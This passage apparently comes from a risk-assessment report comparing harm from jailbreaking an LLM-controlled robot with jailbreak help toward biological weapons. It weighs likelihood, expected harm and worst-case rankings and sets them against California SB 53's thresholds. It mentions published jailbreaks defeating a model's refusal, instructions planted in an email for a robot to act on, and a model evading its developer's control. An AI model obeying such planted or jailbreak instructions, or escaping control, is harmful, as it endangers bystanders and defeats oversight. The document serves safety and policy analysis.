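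Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is supposed to reduce this danger. Someone who has spent weeks writing a catastrophe scenario may start to find it likely, while an underwriter who sees it for the first time can give it a probability close to zero. The separation works only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that equally alarmed underwriters could cause an unjustified ban or delay, especially in the early rounds.

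Their main precedent is a US terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. Because the exercise mainly requires insurers to estimate the damage if the attack happens, it offers much less evidence that they could estimate how likely the attack is, which is the harder problem when comparing jailbreaks.

An assessor could still use the method to fill in a table of outcomes like the one above. Each scenario would have to represent a whole class of similar attacks, because any single detailed story is extremely unlikely. The classes must not overlap, or the assessor will count the same deaths twice. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that scenarios include a point at which a different decision would have prevented the disaster. This might be a supplier's check on a customer in a weapons scenario, or a speed limit in a robot scenario. Identifying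 these points is useful even if the probability estimates turn out to be poor.

The estimate excludes events that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed.

### Weaker attackers and the number of attempts

A ranking per attempt leaves out how many people try. The break-even severity for total harm in a year is the per-attempt figure multiplied by the ratio of robot attempts to weapons attempts. If 1,000 people a year attempted the robot attack and ten attempted the weapons attack, the break-even would rise from 6.7 to 667 deaths.

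Sandberg and Nelson found that shorter chains favour weaker actors in biological attacks. If the same is true for robots, which is an inference, the typical successful attacker would be someone like a resentful employee or a violent relative. There are many more such people than well-resourced groups, so a short chain could raise both the probability that an attempt succeeds and the number of attempts.

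The inference is weaker than the original result because the original model assumes that power improves an attacker's chances at every step, while some robot steps depend mostly on circumstances, such as whether the victim moves away in time. These steps stop powerful and weak attackers about equally, so they make success rarer but leave the mix of successful attackers about the same. Access to the robot may depend more on where someone works or lives than on their resources.

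Other steps do depend on skill, and by the same reasoning the hardest one matters most. A collision sensor that only an expert could disable would exclude most weak attackers, even if anyone could get round the model's refusal with a published jailbreak. An assessor should therefore identify the hardest step in attacking the robot and ask who can pass it, as well as how often people pass it on average.

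### Likelihood, expected harm and worst case

An assessor can rank the two attacks by likelihood per attack, expected harm or worst case. Each ranking is defensible for a particular decision.

Likelihood per attack is a useful measure for a hospital deciding whether to use an LLM-controlled robot, or for an engineer choosing the robot's protective layers. They want to know whether a successful jailbreak would hurt someone in the building, and they can do little about biological weapons. In the example, the robot ranks first on this measure by a factor of 67. However, the measure does not distinguish a bruise from a massacre or account for how many people will attempt each attack.

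Expected harm suits a government dividing a safety budget between dangers, or an insurer setting a price. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses it to compare companies' rules on misuse, because those rules differ in wording and in the capabilities they describe. In the example, the order depends on whether the weapon's average is above 6.7 deaths, and that average depends on the tail. Expected harm also treats 1,000 attacks that kill one person each as equal to one attack that kills 1,000, although the single attack might overwhelm hospitals and do lasting damage to a society. An estimate of expected harm can also look precise when nobody can check its inputs.

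Ranking attacks by their worst case suits people who plan for emergencies or set limits on the most dangerous capabilities. It puts the weapon first however unlikely each step is, as long as the attack is possible. One argument for this method is that people can often estimate the most harm an attack could do better than they can estimate a tiny probability. Another is that a society may never recover from a large enough loss, so avoiding other harms wouldn't make up for it. But ranking by worst case alone gives a one-in-a-billion danger the same weight as an equally severe one-in-a-hundred danger, and it doesn't account for how often small attacks happen, even if together they kill more people.

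Actual rules often mix these approaches. Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons assistance, as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". This combines an average ("expected harm") with a minimum size ("severe scale"). A robot attack that injured one person would not meet the minimum, however often it happened.

### California's threshold

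SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, also sets a minimum level of harm, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the harm must come from a single incident, and the model must materially contribute to it. The law covers only "foreseeable and material" risks but doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material.

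*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* at one point describes the casualty threshold as more than 50 deaths, but the full threshold also counts serious injuries. An attack that killed thirteen people, as the Tokyo subway attack did, would therefore meet it if at least 38 others were seriously injured. The 2001 anthrax letters probably would not qualify, despite their cost, because spending on response and recovery is not clearly property damage.

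The size of the harm alone isn't enough, because the law covers only certain conduct by a model. One kind is expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A chatbot that helped someone build a conventional bomb would not fit this description, however many people the bomb killed. The law also excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad type of model behind chatbots. Robey's remark that a search engine can find most of what chatbot jailbreaks elicit is therefore relevant to the law as well as to uplift.

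Another kind of conduct is an act that would be murder or assault if a person committed it, and that happens without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. This could apply to a robot, but a jailbroken robot may be following an attacker's orders closely, and it is unclear whether that counts as human oversight. The description fits better when an attacker plants an instruction in an email and nobody is watching the robot when it acts. The last kind is a model evading the control of its developer or user.

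In the example, 100,000 robot attempts would kill about 100 people without any single attack coming close to the threshold. The same number of weapons attempts would produce 15 successes and, under the invented distribution, about 190 deaths. Only one success in a hundred would kill more than 50 people, so probably none of the 15 would cross the threshold either. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds a similar pattern in its illustrative model of cyberattacks, where many low-value attacks account for about 73% of the added yearly harm. It warns that a yearly total above $1 billion does not mean that any single incident has crossed the law's threshold.

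SB 53 sets a lower threshold for reporting incidents that have already happened. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and this includes any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. The law does not define loss of control, so it is unclear whether a jailbroken robot that obeyed a malicious order would qualify. The duty also would not apply to every robot, because a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and many robots could run on models trained with fewer.
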